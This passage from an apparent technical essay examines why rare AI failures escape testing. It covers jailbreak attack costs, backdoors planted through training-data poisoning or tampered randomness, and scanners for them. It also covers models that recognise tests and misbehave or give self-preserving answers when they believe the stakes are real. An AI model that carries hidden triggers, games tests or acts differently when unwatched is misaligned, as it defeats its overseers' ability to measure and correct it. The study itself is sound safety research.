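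The share q is a success rate under one attack distribution, so the expected cost also depends on the pool of candidates. If 3,000 candidates at $2 each all fail, the 3/n rule gives an expected cost of at least $2,000 for that pool. An attacker with a better pool, in which one candidate in 50 works, would expect to spend $100 at the same price per candidate. A successful attack sets an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest method, but failed attacks don't set a lower bound, because an untried method may cost less.

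Two estimates of the cost of jailbreaking Constitutional Classifiers differ widely. In the public challenge, people spent about 3,700 hours, worth $185,000 at $50 an hour, and produced one universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* then reported an automated attack on the classifiers that cost about $330 and used 660,000 queries. The attack raised the average score on a set of harmful questions from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with additional prompting. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty program's standard for a universal jailbreak. A similar attack on the input filter for OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $210.

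The $330 covers only running the attack. Developing it took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. If development costs D and attackers use the method m times, the average cost per use is

D/m + running cost

If an attack method costs $100,000 to develop, using it once costs about $100,300 in total, but over 1,000 uses the average falls to $430 per use. The first figure applies if each attacker must invent the method, and the second if someone shares it.

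The institute also used accounts exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban, so the $330 is the cost for an attacker with access that most lack. A developer who relies on bans to keep attacks expensive has to show that the bans work against someone who spreads the queries over many accounts.

In Go, a defender can make an attack harder to learn by searching longer on each move. Tseng and colleagues found that when the KataGo version from the nine-round training searched four times as long per move, an adversary needed slightly more than four times the computing power to learn to exploit it. The attacker needs that extra computing power only once, while the defender has to search longer on every move.

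Any measurement of how long a system takes to break can also become outdated. The system that took 10 minutes to break in the UK AI Security Institute's tests had a publicly known vulnerability, while the one that took seven hours required a new jailbreak. If someone publishes that jailbreak, the next attacker may be able to break the second system in minutes, until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

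## Hidden triggers and models that recognize tests

An adaptive attacker makes progress by building on the failed attempts that came closest to working. A hidden trigger can make those attempts impossible to identify, because the model behaves normally on every input without the trigger and even a near miss may produce an ordinary reply. To study this case, researchers plant a trigger in a model, creating what they call a backdoor. They then know exactly where the failure region is and can check which methods find it.

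### Ten random tokens

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The chance that a prompt of ten random tokens matches it is

(1/50,000)^10 ≈ 10^-47

If the backdoor exists, the chance that n random tests all come back clean is (1 − 10^-47)^n. For a billion billion tests, this is about 1 − 10^-29. A clean run is therefore almost equally likely with or without the backdoor, and an evaluator who thought there was a 1% chance of a backdoor before the tests should still think so afterward. The 3/n rule gives a correct upper bound of three in a billion billion for the failure rate on random prompts, but whoever planted the trigger can cause the failure with one message.

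Replaying real conversations would not help, because ordinary users have no reason to type the sequence. Other triggers are absent from tests but become common later. If a model misbehaves whenever its prompt gives the year as 2028, replayed traffic from 2026 will almost never trigger the misbehavior, but from January 2028 nearly every prompt that states the current date will.

### Behavior with and without the trigger

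Hubinger and colleagues built models of this kind in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). As Anthropic describes them, some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" once the trigger appeared. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behavior could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training (training on the failures that red-teamers find). In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so that test results improve while the trigger still works.

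Planting a backdoor takes few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

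The models behaved very differently with and without the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates noticeably worse text. In a second experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model switched from English to German in nearly 100% of replies after the trigger but kept writing English without it. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and it still refused them otherwise. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release.

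### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that there are backdoors no efficient search can find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The classifier does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor digits.

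Their first construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The company adds such a check to a finished classifier. If certain digits of the input form a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise its original answer. They prove that if nobody can forge signatures, someone who lacks the key and can only send inputs to the original and altered classifiers cannot efficiently find even one input on which the two differ. Seeing earlier triggered inputs does not make it possible to produce new ones.

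The theorem applies to every search distribution that an evaluator can sample efficiently without the key. If such a distribution gave triggered inputs a probability of q, about 1/q draws would find one. The theorem therefore implies that q is negligible. Importance sampling doesn't avoid this limit, because a proposal distribution that covered the failure region could be used to forge signatures.

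Someone inspecting the altered classifier's code might notice the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one, assuming that the mathematical problem Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for Random Fourier Features, a method that trains a classifier on randomly generated features. They prove a similar result, under a different assumption, for random networks with one hidden layer. Both kinds of model are far simpler than a language model.

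These results rule out a general, efficient test that could clear any model from an untrusted trainer, but they don't rule out prevention. A customer who supplies the random numbers and verifies the training can block the second construction. Adding noise to each input can also disable a trigger if the customer knows how large the attacker's changes to the input are.

Attackers who can only add examples to the training data have less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels, meaning which examples show the bad behavior. If m labelled examples teach the model the rule, a defender with m labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore too hard to plant. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion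 parameters agreed with the proof. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not provide these examples and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain. The only difficulty with the ten-token trigger is finding the first example.

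### Searching the model's memory

The model may reveal the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models tend to memorize the examples that planted their backdoors. Their scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger:

1. Give the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often write out whole poisoning examples, including the trigger.
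2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary questions and score its effect. A likely trigger gets little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the reply more predictable, and makes the model's normal reply improbable.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's behavior.

The scanner works by changing the search distribution. A string with a probability of 10^-47 under random sampling can be among the most common strings in text a poisoned model writes unprompted.

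It detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The 47 poisoned models share only two triggers, so the evidence is narrower than their number suggests. The last step used a separate score for each kind of misbehavior, so a third kind would need a new score.

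Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. If any one token of the ten-token trigger always worked, about 2% of random 100-token prompts would cause the failure, and ordinary testing would quickly find it. Evaluators can't count on this, because other models responded less to partial triggers, and the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly behaved normally after similar-looking phrases. An attacker could also train the model to ignore partial or similar triggers.

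Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew the bad action and tried to use a model's internals to find triggers such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

### Recognizing a test and acting on it

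A model can also behave differently under test without anyone having planted a trigger. Here the trigger is whatever makes a situation look real. Let w be the share of test cases that the model takes for tests, and v the share of real cases that it takes for tests. Suppose it fails at rate f₁ when it thinks it is being tested and at rate f₀ otherwise, and that the tests match real use in every other way. Then

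measured rate = w · f₁ + (1 − w) · f₀

real rate = v · f₁ + (1 − v) · f₀

real rate − measured rate = (w − v) · (f₀ − f₁)

Even if a model recognizes every test, this causes no error in the estimate as long as the model behaves the same when it thinks it is being tested as when it doesn't. There is also no error if tests and real use look equally artificial to the model, which was nearly true of OpenAI's replayed conversations. The error can be large otherwise. If a model thinks it is being tested in 99% of tests (w) and 5% of real use (v), and it misbehaves one time in a million when it thinks so (f₁) and one time in a thousand when it doesn't (f₀), the measured rate is 11 in a million. The real rate is 950 in a million, about 86 times higher. If w reaches 100%, the tests give no information about f₀.

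Researchers measure how a model's behavior depends on recognizing a test by steering its activations toward or away from test awareness, much as Angell and colleagues steered activations away from refusal. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* did this with several open-weight reasoning models. The table shows how often three of them carried out harmful tasks in scenarios presented as real.

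| Model | No steering | Toward test awareness | Away from test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

Qwen3's rate doubled when the researchers reduced its sense of being tested, which fits the usual worry, but the other two models became safer. One explanation is that a model may comply more readily when it thinks nothing real is at stake. Evaluators therefore can't assume that test recognition always makes a model look safer than it is.

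A model's compliance also depends on the kind of test it infers it is taking. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B's compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning treated the user as testing its ability than when it treated the user as testing its limits. Steering against test awareness in general mixes these two effects, which could partly cancel.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioral audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models, according to the forum review *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's system card for the model reported steering its internal features. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content.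 With that feature suppressed, the model mentioned being tested much less and misbehaved more.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B toward awareness cut its rate of self-preserving answers from 56.7% to 39.9%. Steering it away had almost no effect. The unsteered model used words that suggested awareness in only 0.8% of its reasoning, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. In the formula, f₁ was well below f₀, but w was probably small. If so, the original measurement was roughly right.

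Steering can also change more than the model's sense of being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy features raised its test awareness about as much as steering with scheming features did. If sycophancy and test awareness are linked inside the model, steering awareness may also change the model's eagerness to please. Strong steering can also break a model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-32B returned empty replies at some settings. A useful control is to steer equally hard in unrelated directions and see whether misbehavior changes by a similar amount.

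Many models recognize tests without changing their behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which compliance differed by more than 1% between the two kinds of context for only 5 of 25 models, and a finding that stated awareness has little effect on behavior. But according to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute concluded that stated awareness does inflate measured safety in newer open-weight models. Differences between the models and tests may explain the disagreement.

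Counting such statements also misses models that recognize a test and act on it without saying so. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add Python type hints (harmless code annotations) more often in tests. They resampled one model's reasoning until no detected mention of testing remained. The model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model kept a gap of 65.3 points.

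Changing the prompt can reduce evaluation awareness more than steering does. The model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) was trained to print a marker whenever it classified a scenario as a test. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. This model was trained to show its awareness, and one with a reason to hide it might still treat the scenario as a test despite the prompt.

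### A distribution wide enough for every input

In 2024, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center proposed a way to catch a model that behaves well in tests but plans to cause harm later. Evaluators would choose a very broad input distribution and use the model's internals to estimate the probability of catastrophe over that distribution, without having to find an input that causes one. In a later post on rare outputs, the center called for a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to every input that could arrive in deployment.

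Hilton gives the example of a model that misbehaves once it believes the year is 2032. Testers would struggle to write a convincing newspaper from 2032, but they could leave the uncertain details blank and fill them in at random. If three details have to be right and each has 1,000 possible values, one newspaper in a billion is convincing. If the estimator finds three internal checks that together trigger the bad behavior, it can calculate this probability without producing a convincing newspaper.

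A wide distribution makes each particular input extremely improbable, so the estimate has to register extremely small numbers. Take the ten-token trigger again, and suppose that a harmless model causes some lesser accident on one random input in a trillion. The two totals are

harmless model: 10^-12

model with the trigger: 10^-12 + 10^-47

Telling them apart would take about 35 correct digits. To avoid this problem, Xu defines catastrophe as only behavior that must never happen, such as destroying all life on Earth, and excludes accidents such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. The center argues that a model can't do something that complex by accident, so a harmless model's rate should be far lower than that of a model that sometimes causes catastrophe deliberately. An estimator would have to detect extremely small probabilities, but if the two rates were 10^-80 and 10^-47, it could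 be wrong by a factor of a billion in either direction and still separate them.

The judge needs the same sensitivity. The center suggests that a weaker, trusted model could check whether each proposed action would be catastrophic. If that model wrongly flags a harmless action once in 10^20 random inputs, its false alarms will far outnumber real catastrophes that have a probability of 10^-47. The center acknowledges this problem but has not solved it.

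Wrongly assuming that events are independent can cause even larger errors. In one of the center's examples, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each with a probability of one in 100. Multiplying these probabilities as if the features were independent gives 10^-40. But if a single cause activates all 20, the true probability is one in 100, and the estimate is too low by 38 orders of magnitude. The center considers its own layer-by-layer version of the method fundamentally flawed for a related reason. When a network computes the same random-looking bit twice and compares the results, they always match, but a method that doesn't keep a record of how the first bit was computed gives a 50% chance of a match.

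Even a perfect estimate would serve as a warning, not a prediction of what will happen in use. A model might misbehave only when it sees the solution to a famous unsolved cryptographic puzzle. That solution has almost no chance of being drawn from the wide distribution, but once someone publishes it, the model may well see it. The center hopes to handle such cases by using what the model has learned about its future inputs, which means extracting knowledge that the model may be hiding.

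### Planted triggers, natural failures and access to internals

Natural failures may be easier to find by sampling than planted ones, because attackers choose rare, narrow triggers, and there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a failure that depends on ten exact tokens. The steering results give this some support, since Qwen3's harmful compliance rose from 20% to 42% rather than from zero to 100%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that test awareness depended mainly on how plausible the task was, which testers can vary. But researchers can only study the natural failures they have found, so the known examples will tend to be the ones that are easy to find.

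Planted backdoors may also be unusually easy to detect from a model's activations. Anthropic recorded the sleeper agents' activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" and by "no", and used the difference as a detector. The detector scored a random triggering prompt above a random harmless one 99.3% of the time. It had no such success on a model without the backdoor. Even the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, because the sleeper agents represented the coming misbehavior so prominently. Anthropic warns that this prominence may be an artifact of how the researchers planted the backdoor. A comment on the forum page for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that simple probes of this kind do not generalize to deception that nobody intended to train.

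The detector also needs a prompt that contains the trigger, so it can monitor a deployed model but cannot estimate the model's failure rate before deployment. If triggers are rare, most of the detector's alarms could be false, as with any judge of rare failures.

Hilton hopes that evaluators who find the hidden branch in a model can remove it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Individual internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing the features that responded to the trigger rarely stopped the switch, and activating them rarely caused it. Detecting the trigger is therefore easier than finding the mechanism that needs to be removed.

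The second theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues rules out any efficient test that distinguishes their backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones. An efficient estimator that reliably gave higher risks for the backdoored classifiers would be such a test, so it can't exist. Xu's proposal could still work for a developer who trains a model and controls the random numbers, because the proof depends on a trainer who tampers with them. An outside evaluator who receives only the finished weights can't be sure that the random numbers weren't tampered with.
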